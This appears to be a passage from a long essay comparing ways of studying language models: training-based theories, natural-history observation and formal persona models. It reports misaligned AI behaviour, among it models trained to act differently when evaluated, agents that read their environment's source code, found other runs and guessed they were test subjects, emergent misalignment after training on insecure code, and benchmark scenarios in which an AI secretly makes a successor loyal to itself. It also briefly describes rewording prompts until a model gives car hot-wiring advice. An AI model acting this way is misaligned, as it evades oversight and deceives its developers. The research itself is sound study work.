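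The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Across five tasks, the probability of the answer had a significant effect in all but two comparisons. The exceptions were Gemini's decoding of ciphers, which was wrong every time, and Claude 3's acronyms. The probability of the input mattered little in most tasks, as the researchers had predicted, but it mattered a great deal when models had to give a public figure's date of birth. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so the person must have appeared in the model's training text. This supports the theory, because the same analysis implied both where the input would matter and where it would not.

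The 2024 version also acknowledges that next-word prediction may not be the only cause. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely sentences, and any system that learns from statistics would probably do better at common tasks. The evidence therefore supports a theory about learning from text more strongly than one about predicting the next word. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train networks on the same text with different objectives.

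### A model trained to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through problems step by step before answering. If the effects came from next-word prediction, extensive training of another kind might remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on the preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

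The probability of the answer still affected o1's performance in all four tasks tested. On ciphers, o1 was right 92% of the time for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable. The figures for GPT-4 had been 51% and 13%, so o1 was far more accurate, but the gap had not narrowed. It also used more tokens (the small pieces models divide text into) on reasoning when the answer was improbable.

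The effect of task familiarity mostly disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time. Scores this close to the maximum could easily hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. o1 then sorted lists of words that all began with "i" better in alphabetical order than in reverse, and decoded improbable sentences better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. It also used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, but about the same number on both versions of the other three. The two versions of the acronym task therefore still differed in difficulty, despite nearly identical accuracy.

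McCoy and colleagues thought these results fitted their approach. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason, so it should be good at step-by-step tasks, and had probably also trained it to predict text, so traces of that training should remain. This explanation is reasonable, but they worked it out after seeing the results. They had not predicted that the effect of familiarity would shrink more than the effect of the answer, and without knowing how much of each kind of training OpenAI used, they could have explained almost any mixture of the two effects. A riskier test would be to predict how the gap will change as a developer adds more reasoning training.

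Later evidence on ciphers points the same way, though it is thin. Prabhakar and colleagues (2024), cited in *Strategy-Induct* (2026), found that even GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.1 model did well on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse on others. *Strategy-Induct* introduced a method for writing better prompts, which helped most with the less common shifts and also helped some of the weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini on its low setting. So a better description of the decoding method partly makes up for lack of practice. Developers have released several generations of models since o1, but a newer model that decoded every cipher correctly wouldn't refute McCoy and colleagues, who predict differences only where models make mistakes or have to work harder.

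A theory of this sort depends heavily on what the model's prior actually is. McCoy and colleagues estimated how probable each sentence was with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and not with the models they were testing. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to measure a model's own prior from its behaviour. They gave three small models, from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 families, random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters contain no evidence for any shift, so any consistent preference must come from the model. They described each answer by log-ratios, which compare the probability of each option with that of a reference option, and assumed that

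$$y_i = u + \delta_i + \text{noise},$$

where $y_i$ is the model's answer to prompt $i$, $u$ is the fixed preference they wanted to find, and $\delta_i$ is whatever evidence the prompt contains. Here $\delta_i$ is zero, so $u$ is roughly the average answer. All three models had clear preferences, and each had different ones. Models that developers built to solve much the same problem can therefore end up with different priors, and a theory that mentions only next-word prediction can't explain why. It would need to take account of the text.

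### Changing what a model reads

The cipher experiments compare finished models. Researchers can test a theory of training more directly by changing the training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this to test the idea that models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents. For two more, they supplemented the ordinary text with about 1% of artificial documents, including news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

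The researchers then told the base models that they were AI assistants and gave them thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the scenarios from books, articles and podcasts about AI safety. The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in some of the scenarios. The researchers held out the scenarios based on textbooks so that no document would match them.

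| Training text | Bad choices, matching scenarios | Bad choices, scenarios kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Good depictions of AI worked even on scenarios that the documents had not covered, so the model is unlikely to have simply learned the right answer to each question. Still, the same system wrote both sets of scenarios in the same two-choice format, so the results don't show how a model would behave in a long task with real tools. Adding bad depictions had a small effect on the matching scenarios and none on the others. Removing discussion of AI helped much less than adding good examples. Tice and colleagues point out that the good documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, while a model that has read almost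 nothing about AI has not seen an example of that choice.

They then gave all four models the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read the good depictions chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read bad depictions throughout its training also did better than the ordinary one, contrary to what one would expect if models simply became what they read about. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. But when they added bad depictions only near the end of pre-training, the harm could survive post-training. They say they lack clear explanations for several of these patterns.

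The effect of timing also counts against a simple theory in which only the quantity of text matters. Adding good documents in only the last 1% of base-model training left the finished assistant choosing badly 15% of the time, while adding ten times as many throughout training left it doing so 13% of the time. A developer can therefore try the method on an existing base model. In another experiment, the good depictions did not protect models against emergent misalignment. The persona selection model might lead us to expect some protection, since a model that begins with more weight on a good Assistant should need more evidence to abandon it. But thousands of bad examples may outweigh any starting point, so the failure counts only weakly against that account.

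Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, tested whether training on different text gives a model a different personality. They took one base model, Llama 3 8B, and trained it further on 11 mixtures of text, such as court documents, classic literature, or medical papers with Wikipedia, each about 69 million tokens long. They then gave every version a 1,000-question test of the "Big Five" personality traits. On openness, the version trained on medical papers and Wikipedia scored highest at 3.27, the version trained on court documents scored lowest at 2.77, and the original model scored 3.13.

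These differences are small compared with how much each version's answers varied from question to question, typically by 1.1 to 1.6 points. If about 200 questions measure each trait, a different choice of questions could easily move a score by 0.1. Agreeableness scores across all 12 models ranged only from 2.86 to 3.14, about the spread that such variation would produce by itself. All 11 versions scored lower on extraversion than the original, so further training may have lowered the score whatever the text was about.

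The researchers also tried to explain the scores by features of the training text. They proposed that commands in the text make a model more extraverted. The mathematical mixture had by far the most commands, but the model trained on it was less extraverted than the original (2.99 against 3.33). They then emphasised its agreeableness, which they attributed to mathematicians' habit of writing "we". The technical forums and code also contained many personal pronouns, yet the model trained on them scored low on agreeableness, which the researchers attributed to frustration in the forum posts. With five features and only 11 mixtures, they could find an explanation for almost any pattern of scores. A better test would be to predict the score for a twelfth mixture before training on it. The experiment shows that further training shifts a model's answers to a questionnaire, but it doesn't yet support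 a theory of which text produces which trait.

### Secret training data and single runs

One obvious objection to theories of training is that the most important training is secret. OpenAI doesn't disclose the text behind GPT-4 or the methods behind o1, so McCoy and colleagues had to guess at both. This matters less for claims that need only rough frequencies, since in any large collection of English, people sort words alphabetically more often than in reverse. The objection is more serious for claims about dispositions, which might depend on a small amount of text or on details of post-training that no outsider knows. Tice and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own models and publishing the data. But they acknowledge that these models are far behind the frontier, and that they did not try reinforcement learning for reasoning, which leading developers now use widely. Applying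 a theory tested only on small, open models to large, secret ones requires assuming that the same regularities hold.

Chance is another problem. Training starts from random parameter values, set by a number called the random seed, so the same data and method can produce different models. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each mixture of text, because every run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. The uncertainties they report come from rewording the prompt in eight ways, which shows how much a given model's answers vary with the wording but not how much another training run would differ. They cite studies that found training surprisingly stable from one seed to another, but they couldn't check this for their own models' choices.

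Whether this matters depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the rate of bad choices varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. A rise from 45% to 51% would be unremarkable, but a fall from 45% to 9% would be about five standard deviations. So variation between runs could easily explain the evidence that bad depictions make a base model worse, but it probably doesn't explain the effect of good depictions. As with Yarkoni's single picture, asking the same model more questions would not reduce this uncertainty.

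Evolutionary biologists also have to allow for chance, and for their own ability to invent adaptive explanations. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised biologists for assuming that almost every feature of an animal must be an adaptation. McCoy and colleagues cite them, and accept that many properties of language models may not follow from the problem the models were trained to solve. Their theory does not explain why Claude 3 could decode some rare shifts that GPT-4 could not.

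Knowing how often a training method produces trustworthy models helps a developer interpret a safety test of a particular model. This partly answers the most practical objection to a theory of tendencies, that it may not tell a developer about the model it is about to release. The developer still has to test that model, but the method's success rate affects how likely a model that passes is to be trustworthy. Suppose the test catches 80% of untrustworthy models and never fails a trustworthy one. If the method produces trustworthy models 95% of the time, a model that passes is trustworthy with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2), or about 99%. If the method succeeds only half the time, the probability is about 83%. A theory of training could provide an estimate of the success rate, though at present nobody can afford enough runs of a large model to measure it directly.

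### Persona accounts as theories of training

Persona accounts are partly theories of training too. Marks and colleagues claim that pre-training teaches a model many characters and post-training selects among them, which describes what each stage produces. Like McCoy and colleagues, they start from what a network needs to predict text and use Bayes' rule, but their prior covers characters rather than sentences.

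The pressure to predict text and the Assistant's personality each explain things that the other does not. The statistics of English help us understand why GPT-4 read "chanted" as "changed", while the Assistant's personality does not. But the pressure to predict text doesn't by itself imply that training on insecure code will make a model wish harm on people. To predict that, we also need to know what kind of person would write such code. Some researchers instead explain the result by the optimiser, which may favour broad changes to a model over narrow ones.

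The accounts would differ most if developers changed their methods substantially. The persona selection model depends on post-training building the Assistant mostly from material learned in pre-training. Long reinforcement learning might make the Assistant less dependent on that material, since it can reward behaviour that no character in the pre-training text showed. Marks and colleagues say they want to know how much their account depends on a model's size and training. Studying finished assistants alone can't show this, because researchers would need to vary the amount of post-training and see when the Assistant stops resembling any character in the text.

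## The case for careful description before theory

Experimenters have mostly chosen which behaviours of language models to study by inventing tests for them. Defenders of natural history think this is too narrow a starting point for a theory. They want researchers to observe what models do, record it systematically and sort it into kinds before anyone tries to explain it. Otherwise, they think, a theory may fit models' answers to the questions experimenters happened to ask and little else.

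### The stage that social psychology skipped

Scientific American's *Natural History is Dying, and We Are All the Losers* traces natural history from Aristotle, who made detailed observations of sea creatures, to its flourishing in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Carl Linnaeus sorted species into genera and genera into larger groups without any theory of evolution. A century later, Darwin explained that living things fall into groups within groups because they descend from common ancestors. The classification was good evidence for his theory partly because naturalists had drawn it up without the theory in mind.

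In 2001 the psychologist Paul Rozin argued that social psychology had skipped careful description. He drew on Solomon Asch's view that psychologists should know what they are trying to explain before they ask what causes it. According to Rozin, social psychologists had copied mature sciences by testing precise hypotheses with controlled experiments. These methods suit a field that has already identified its main phenomena in ordinary life, worked out which features of them stay constant, and found simple systems in which to study them. He thought social psychology had done little of this. He also thought that psychologists had copied a caricature of mature science, since biologists publish many purely descriptive studies and often start from what he called "informed curiosity", without a hypothesis.

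Newell had complained that nobody connected psychology's findings, but Rozin doubted that psychologists had chosen the right things to study. Jane Goodall's work shows how much the choice can matter. In 1960 she saw chimpanzees use sticks to extract termites from their mounds, when most scientists believed that only humans used tools. Someone who tested chimpanzees only by giving them levers to press would not have seen this. According to Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?*, many critics called her sentimental, but researchers have since described tool use in elephants, dolphins, crabs and birds.

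### Tinbergen's four questions

In 1963 Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the study of animal behaviour, especially in natural conditions), set out four questions to ask about anything an animal does. One of his examples was the black-headed gull, which removes the broken eggshell from its nest soon after a chick hatches. The table applies his questions to the gull and to a chat model that tends to agree with users' mistakes.

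| Question | The gull | The chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: what produces the behaviour now? | The sight of something pale and thin-edged near the nest | Some pattern in the model's activations |
| Development: how did it arise in this individual? | Instinct, adjusted by experience of its own eggs | Particular training examples |
| Function: what keeps the behaviour going? | Predators find fewer nests | Users may rate agreeable replies highly, so companies keep them |
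| Evolution: how did it arise over generations? | Ground-nesting ancestors needed hidden nests, while kittiwakes, which nest on cliffs, leave the shells | Developers reuse data and methods from earlier models |

Tinbergen moved quickly from observation to experiment. He noticed that a gull leaves its chicks exposed while it carries away the broken eggshell, and reasoned that the habit must bring some benefit that outweighs this risk. He then laid out eggs with and without broken shells beside them, and crows and other gulls took more of the eggs that had shells nearby.

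Iyad Rahwan and his colleagues applied the four questions to machines in a 2019 article in *Nature* called "Machine behaviour". They pointed out that the people who studied algorithms were mostly the ones who built them, and mainly checked whether an algorithm did its job. They proposed studying machines individually, in groups and together with people, as ethologists study animals. The article appeared before ChatGPT, so its examples included trading algorithms and self-driving cars. An algorithm's behaviour can spread without helping the people it affects, because companies copy whatever serves their own purposes.

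The four questions also show that some explanations of language models don't compete. A study of the activations that make a model flatter people is about mechanism, and an account of which training examples taught it to do so is about development. Both could be right, whereas two different accounts of which training examples were responsible would compete.

*Language Is More Than Text* (2023) compares language models with people under similar headings. It concludes that human language and language models serve similar functions but have entirely different histories and ways of learning, and it likens studying a model to learn about human language to studying a hot-air balloon to learn how birds fly. The warning is for people who want to learn about humans, but it also supports the natural historians, because if models differ this much from people, tests designed for people are a poor way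 to find out what models do.

### Field work on language models

Quentin Feuillade-Montixi brought ethology to language models in 2023 with *Large Language Model Ethology*, a series of forum posts meant to suggest lines of research rather than lay rigorous foundations. In this method, researchers interact with the model as well as observe it. For example, a researcher who wants to know when a chat model will give illegal advice might ask how to hot-wire a car, trying different wordings until one works. She would then change one detail at a time, such as where the user is stranded or how panicked the user sounds, and might find that the model helps more often when the emergency seems real. She can return to any point in the conversation and send a different message, whereas Goodall couldn't rerun an encounter with a chimpanzee.

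Larissa Schiavo's 2026 version, which she called LLM naturalism, stays closer to Goodall's method. In *Naturalism in the study of LLMs*, Carrigan quotes her description of it as a largely qualitative method of observing subjects in their natural environment and taking notes. Schiavo thinks good naturalists notice recurring patterns, name them and pass the questions on to people who build controlled tests or study models' activations. She also thinks observation has become more important now that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. For example, Hua and colleagues trained a Llama Nemotron model to behave differently under evaluation, so a test of it could have given a false picture of how it ordinarily behaves.

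Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, published field notes of this kind in *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* (2026). She let instances of Claude and Qwen write short stories and found that they all had a similar mood. In each, a character whose skills nobody nearby needed noticed the details of their world and quietly longed for a better fit. Salamon thought this resembled the situation of a language model, although every character was human. She admitted it might just be the kind of story models most often write. She also reported that models do better work when she shows some appreciation or explains why a task matters.

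### Thirteen agents on an island

One person's notes on a few chatbots are far less systematic than Linnaeus's work. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) observed models much more systematically in *Is this machine playing?*. They connected a coding assistant, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island. The island had raised platforms, the highest of which was named the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received a text list of objects and their positions, and acted through six commands, such as MoveTo, Place and Throw. It had no assigned task, but its instructions described it as curious and easily bored, and an automatic message prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour the island reset and the agent lost its memory of the session, except for what it had written in its files.

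The researchers ran thirteen such agents for thirty hours each, from identical starting conditions. Agent 9 spelled out its name in cubes, set up cubes as bowling pins, and accidentally threw the ring into the sea, then built a heart as a memorial to the ring. Agent 12 laid out a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, including a butterfly and a sailboat, and never stepped onto a raised platform. Eight of the thirteen reached the Spire, one in the second hour and another in the thirtieth.

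To turn this into data, Cloos and colleagues made an ethogram, a fixed list of behaviours that ethologists use to record what an animal is doing. They watched replays, noted what the agents did, and used the notes to draw up 25 labels under five headings: building, ground patterns, sport, climbing and experiments. Most definitions were concrete; a "tall tower", for example, is a single column of at least ten blocks. Each heading had an "other" label for behaviour that fitted nothing else, and three further labels covered working on files, resting and interruptions by the company that supplied the model. Claude Opus 4.7 then divided every transcript into spans of at least five minutes and gave each span one label, based on what the agent did rather than its broader aims.

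The researchers had to label every minute, so they couldn't keep only the charming episodes. But the five-minute rule hides brief behaviour. Near the end of one hour, agent 1 took a last walk through some scattered blocks, because they would vanish at the reset, and said goodbye to its world. The timeline probably counted this as part of whatever the agent did before it.

### What a test would have missed

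Several agents found that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher than one thrown from the ground, because it keeps the agent's upward speed. The researchers couldn't have designed a test for this technique because they didn't know their island allowed it. GPT-5.5 had added the rule without being asked when it wrote the code for throwing. When the researchers later erased every mention of the technique from agent 1's files, the agent's typical time to land a block on the Spire without climbing rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

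Agent 12 would score zero on a climbing test because, early on, it recorded as verified that jumping lifts the body by about two centimetres, and it advised its later selves not to waste time on climbing. The other twelve agents, running on the same model, learned to combine a jump with a move and got onto the platforms. Someone who saw only Agent 12's score might conclude that the model can't climb, when the failure came from a mistake that one copy had written down.

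The most surprising behaviour came from early runs, before the researchers isolated the agents from the rest of the computer. Some agents read the source code of their own world. Some found other runs in progress and began interacting with them. Others inferred from folder names and layout that they were the subjects of an experiment, and wrote notes about what it might be testing. Isolating the agents was sensible for a controlled study, but it means the published ethogram leaves out behaviour that safety researchers would particularly want to know about.

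Cloos and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned anything in the thirty hours. They gave the experienced agents and thirteen fresh ones the same four tasks, with an hour for each. Eight experienced agents built more than two towers of five blocks, compared with two fresh agents. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, and the fresh ones put 3.5. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower, and two experienced agents did worse than any fresh one. Agent 7, a weak tower-builder, had written in its notes that placing cubes on top of one another was unreliable and that it was better to throw them. When the researchers erased this advice, its towers got taller.

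It is less clear how much of this applies to language models in general. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 did far less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground. Removing the description of the agent as curious and easily bored made no clear difference to Opus 4.7, though the researchers tried this on only five agents. Five runs are too few to find rare behaviour reliably. If one agent in thirteen avoids climbing, as agent 12 did, the chance that none of five agents will avoid it is $(12/13)^5$, or 67%.

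The researchers conclude that their agents did not simply wait when nobody told them what to do, but this conclusion depends partly on the set-up. Without hourly resets, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers introduced them. A naturalist studying what a model does when left alone might have counted the idling as a finding.

### Looking with concepts in mind

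Critics of natural history doubt that anyone can describe first and theorise later. The philosopher Karl Popper used to tell students to observe carefully and write down what they observed, and they asked what he wanted them to observe. Darwin made a similar point in an 1861 letter, recalling someone's remark that if geologists only observed and never theorised, they might as well go into a gravel pit and count the pebbles. Philosophers call observation "theory-laden" because what people notice, and the words they use for it, depend on what they already believe.

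The island study has clear examples. Agents sometimes replied to the automatic message with a single dot and did nothing. The ethogram classifies such pauses as resting, because the agents often described them as a deliberate break. But the agents had also been instructed not to waste time in an endless exchange with the automatic message, so the dot may just have been a short way to comply. Calling an activity "play" is a stronger claim. The researchers took four signs of play from earlier writers such as the historian Johan Huizinga: inventing one's own rules, repeating an activity with variations, make-believe, and doing things for their own sake. They had another model, Claude Opus 5, score the transcripts for these signs. A search for make-believe in the writing of a model trained on human stories is likely to find some.

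A reasonable reply is that concepts can guide observation without determining what researchers find. Biologists who watched unrelated wolves in captivity described fierce contests for rank, and the idea of the "alpha wolf" came from this work. L. David Mech, who had helped to popularise the idea, later corrected it after studying packs in the wild and finding that most were parents with their offspring.

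Fixed coding rubrics also let researchers measure how far a description depends on who makes it. Two people label the same recordings without consulting each other, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa compares their agreement with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the proportion of spans on which they agree and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance. Suppose they agree on 80% of spans. If each of them labels half the spans "building" and half "other", chance alone gives 50%, and kappa is 0.6. If each uses "building" for 90% of spans, chance gives 82%, and kappa falls slightly below zero, so the same 80% agreement would show nothing.

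High agreement between two models would be less reassuring, because they may share the same habits of description. argmin's *Language Models and Automated Reification* raises a related worry about interpretability researchers who ask a language model what a statistical pattern means. The model always supplies a plausible name, and the researchers may then treat the named thing as real. Cloos and colleagues partly avoid this problem, since they drew up the labels themselves from watching replays. But Opus 4.7 applied the labels to transcripts it had produced itself, and it relied heavily on what the agents wrote about themselves, which can mislead. Agent 10 once celebrated a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then checked its own record and found that the cube had never really left its hands. It would be useful to have human coders label the replays without seeing the agents' commentary.

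### Chosen stories and leading questions

Another weakness of field notes is that a chatbot responds to everything the observer writes, whereas Goodall's chimpanzees did not adjust their behaviour to suit her theories. Carrigan thinks this problem is much larger than the familiar one of participant-observers affecting the people they study. A commenter on Salamon's post compared such work to attempts to teach gorillas sign language, in which the teachers turned out to be leading the animals. Salamon's storytellers had spent many hours on introspective exercises she had set them, which could easily have shaped the mood of their stories.

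Observers change too. Another commenter gave a chatbot a name and an animated face and talked to it every day, and after about a week he felt that he was talking to a person. A third returned many times to a passage written by a Llama 2 model because it sounded profound, but never got a useful idea from it. People also tend to publish striking conversations and not dull ones, so readers can't tell how common any behavior is.

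Naturalists can fix the selection problem by saving everything, as Cloos and colleagues did, or by sampling conversations at random. The observer's influence is harder to remove, but researchers can measure it. They could ask several hundred fresh instances for a short story, with no exercises beforehand, and have people who don't know the hypothesis compare the results with stories by humans. If the theme of unneeded skills appeared only after long introspective conversations, Salamon's guess about the models' own situation would lose most of its support. Vaugrante and colleagues have already found some evidence against her claim about explaining why a task matters. Emotional pleas, which often tell a model how important its answer is, produced no significant gain, though the study's questions had little in common with the long collaborative work that Salamon described.

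Examining a model's internal activations can help researchers assess what it says about itself. In an interview with Rodriguez, Robert Long, who founded the organisation Eleos AI to study whether AI systems might suffer, described questioning a Claude model before its release. It often spoke of loneliness between conversations and distress at losing its memories. Long doesn't dismiss such reports, but he wondered whether it really felt these things. Researchers have found that questions about what it is like to be Claude activate units associated with pretending to be happy. Neither observation shows what Claude feels, but experimenters can manipulate those units. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* warns that matching such patterns to everyday psychological words is too fragile by itself. It argues that studies of activations should rest on behaviour that researchers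 have tested severely in many realistic settings.

### From description to explanation

The remaining objection is that description may never lead to a theory. Even Boero, a biologist who wants more natural history, admits that naturalists often enjoy collecting so much that they never organise their data into anything general. Darwin also collected, but he then connected what he found. *Large Language Model Ethology* hasn't produced a theory so far, and its author held back about 80% of the original series because it didn't satisfy him. Darwin could also still observe the species Linnaeus had described a century earlier, whereas companies replace a language model within months.

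The island study shows that description can lead to explanation quickly, at least on a small scale. After watching the agents, the researchers suspected that the agents' skills were stored in their written notes, and they tested this by editing the notes. When they erased the trick of breaking the rock to make extra cubes from agent 2's files, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other three tasks did not change. A general loss of ability would have lowered the other scores too, so the test could have produced evidence against their hypothesis.

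But this explains only how the agents kept what they had learned. Cloos and colleagues say they did not identify what produces the play. A persona theorist could say Opus 4.7 is writing a curious character, and someone who prefers McCoy and colleagues' approach could point out that hearts, basketball and the constellation Orion are all common in human writing. The ethogram fits both explanations only loosely, since GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 also learned from human writing and received the same description of themselves, yet did much less.

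Keeping description strictly before experiment may matter less than Rozin's argument suggests. In Denim and Tweed's *Natural history is dying; long live the natural historians* (2026), a biologist who studies Joshua trees says natural history both prompts research questions and supports later work. He spent several springs in the desert on experiments that mostly failed, and he credits that time for much of what he knows about the trees and their pollinators. Researchers on language models could likewise observe and experiment side by side. They could also accumulate descriptions as models change, because Cloos and colleagues have released the island's software. Anyone could put the next model through the same thirty hours, use the same labels, and ask theorists beforehand to predict which activities it will take up.

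## The case for turning verbal accounts into formal models

People who favour formal models, written as equations or programs, think most theories stated only in words are too vague. Before the island study, for example, a persona theorist might well have predicted that Claude Opus 4.7 would build things, play games and write some sentimental notes there. She could hardly have said how many of the thirteen agents would reach the Spire, or which result would count against her theory.

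### Gaps that words hide

In 2021 Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argued that building a computational model forces psychologists to notice what their theories leave out. In one of their examples, many people are surprised to learn that one 18-inch pizza is more food than two 12-inch pizzas (about 254 square inches versus 226), although they learned at school how to find the area of a circle. Knowing the theory doesn't help until someone does the calculation. The same year, Denny Borsboom and colleagues recommended that psychologists turn a rough explanation into a formal model and then check whether the model produces the effect. This check is easy to skip with a verbal explanation, because readers supply the missing steps themselves, and two readers may supply different ones.

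The persona selection model has a gap of this kind. Under this model, post-training leaves a probability distribution over versions of the Assistant. Suppose a malicious version has 68% of the weight and answers ordinary questions harmfully 30% of the time, while the other versions never do. One reader might assume that the language model settles on one version for a whole conversation, and another that it draws a new version for each reply. Both expect a harmful answer to about 20% of first questions. After one harmful answer, the first reader expects another 30% of the time, while the second still expects one 20% of the time. Someone writing the persona selection model as a program would have to choose between these assumptions. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model also doesn't predict how coherent a persona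 will be after fine-tuning.

### Conditioning with numbers

The claim that post-training works like conditioning is the easiest part of the account to formalise. Let $w_k$ be the weight on character $k$. The model's reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then a weighted mixture of what the characters would write,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k\, P(y \mid x, k),$$

and training on that reply changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

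$$w_k' = \frac{w_k\, P(y \mid x, k)}{\sum_j w_j\, P(y \mid x, j)}.$$

The example has three characters, a competent programmer, a careless one and a malicious one, and a model trained on insecure code that the user didn't request. The numbers in the first two rows of the table are invented.

| | Competent | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Chance of writing insecure code unasked | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
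| Weight after 1 example | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Weight after 2 examples | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Weight after 5 examples | 0.00003 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

For the first example, we multiply each starting weight by the chance below it, which gives 0.045, 0.045 and 0.009, and divide each product by their total, 0.099. Repeating this four more times gives the last row.

The calculation supports the verbal argument, since the malicious character ends up with most of the weight. It also predicts that the model should pass through a careless stage before it becomes malicious, which the verbal argument doesn't mention. The result depends on the malicious character writing insecure code more often than the careless one. The verbal argument leaves out this condition too, because saying that a malicious programmer "often" writes insecure code doesn't specify how the two compare. If a saboteur did so only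 half the time to avoid getting caught, the examples would never favour malice over carelessness, and the weights would settle at 0.9 for the careless character and 0.1 for the malicious one, however long training lasted.

The formula also covers inoculation prompting, in which the user asks for the insecure code. If all three characters comply 95% of the time, each weight is multiplied by 0.95, and dividing by the total restores the starting weights, however many examples there are. But if the malicious character complies 95% of the time and the other two 90%, the malicious one overtakes the competent one after 84 examples. By the end of the 6,000 examples that Betley and colleagues used, it would have practically all the weight. Real characters would surely differ by that much, so the simple formula implies that inoculation should usually fail.

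### Why five examples are not enough

Real models also change far more slowly than the formula implies. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open-weight models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, saved copies during training, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. When a model became broadly misaligned, the last copy that did not differ significantly from its secure-code counterpart had seen roughly 1,000 to 4,600 examples. The formula needs only five, so it is too fast by a factor of several hundred. It also implies that every model with any initial weight on the malicious character will switch, because each example multiplies the odds of malicious over competent by 18, but only 2 of the 12 models became misaligned in both training runs.

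The obvious repair is to discount the evidence, because thousands of similar pieces of insecure code reveal less about their author than thousands of independent facts would. Suppose that $N$ examples count as only $N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. For 1,000 examples to count as five, the exponent $1-\alpha$ must be about 0.23. The same discount makes the formal model consistent with inoculation, because 6,000 examples would then count as fewer than eight, and the small difference in compliance would raise the malicious character's weight only from 0.01 to about 0.015. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) finds that the very first step of fine-tuning already has some connection with broad misalignment. A discount fits this finding too, since the malicious character could gain weight from the start and still have too little to show in the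 language model's answers.

A discount can't explain why models learn a narrow skill well before they become broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93% of the narrow skill, on average, before any broad misalignment appeared. In the mixture, a model can write more insecure code only by giving more weight to the characters who write it. It starts by writing such code 10% of the time and can reach at most 90%. When it has made 93% of that gain, the malicious character already has 86% of the weight, so broad misalignment should be close to its peak. Discounting slows both changes equally, so it doesn't separate them. The formal model therefore needs some way for the Assistant to pick up a habit without becoming a different character. Marks and colleagues' verbal account allows for this, since they accept that post-training can teach new skills, but a modeller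 would also have to specify how much of each example's effect goes to the skill and how much to the character.

The chance that a character would write some text must also depend on who is supposed to be speaking. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put the same harmful answers into prompts in different forms, such as demonstrations to follow, evidence or the output of a software tool. Presenting them as demonstrations raised broad misalignment by 30 to 32 percentage points in a susceptible Gemini model. The mixture can account for this, because text that the Assistant did not write is about equally likely whatever the Assistant is like, so it should leave the weights nearly unchanged.

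The mixture has no term for reply length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately, but that differences in reply length explained most of the effect. A modeller who had fitted the mixture to the initial result would have used data that largely reflected reply length to estimate how fast a good character recovers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct, which the mixture cannot represent by reweighting a fixed list of characters.

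### Examples and steering in one equation

Researchers have already fitted a discounted formula to real models, for examples placed in a prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compared two ways of pushing a chat model into a persona. One was to show it many exchanges in which the Assistant answers as that persona would. The other was steering, which means adding a persona vector to the model's activations. (Tomer Ullman, who made Kosinski's popcorn bag transparent, is one of the authors.) They proposed that examples act as evidence and that steering changes the prior, so the two should add up on a scale of log odds:

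$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

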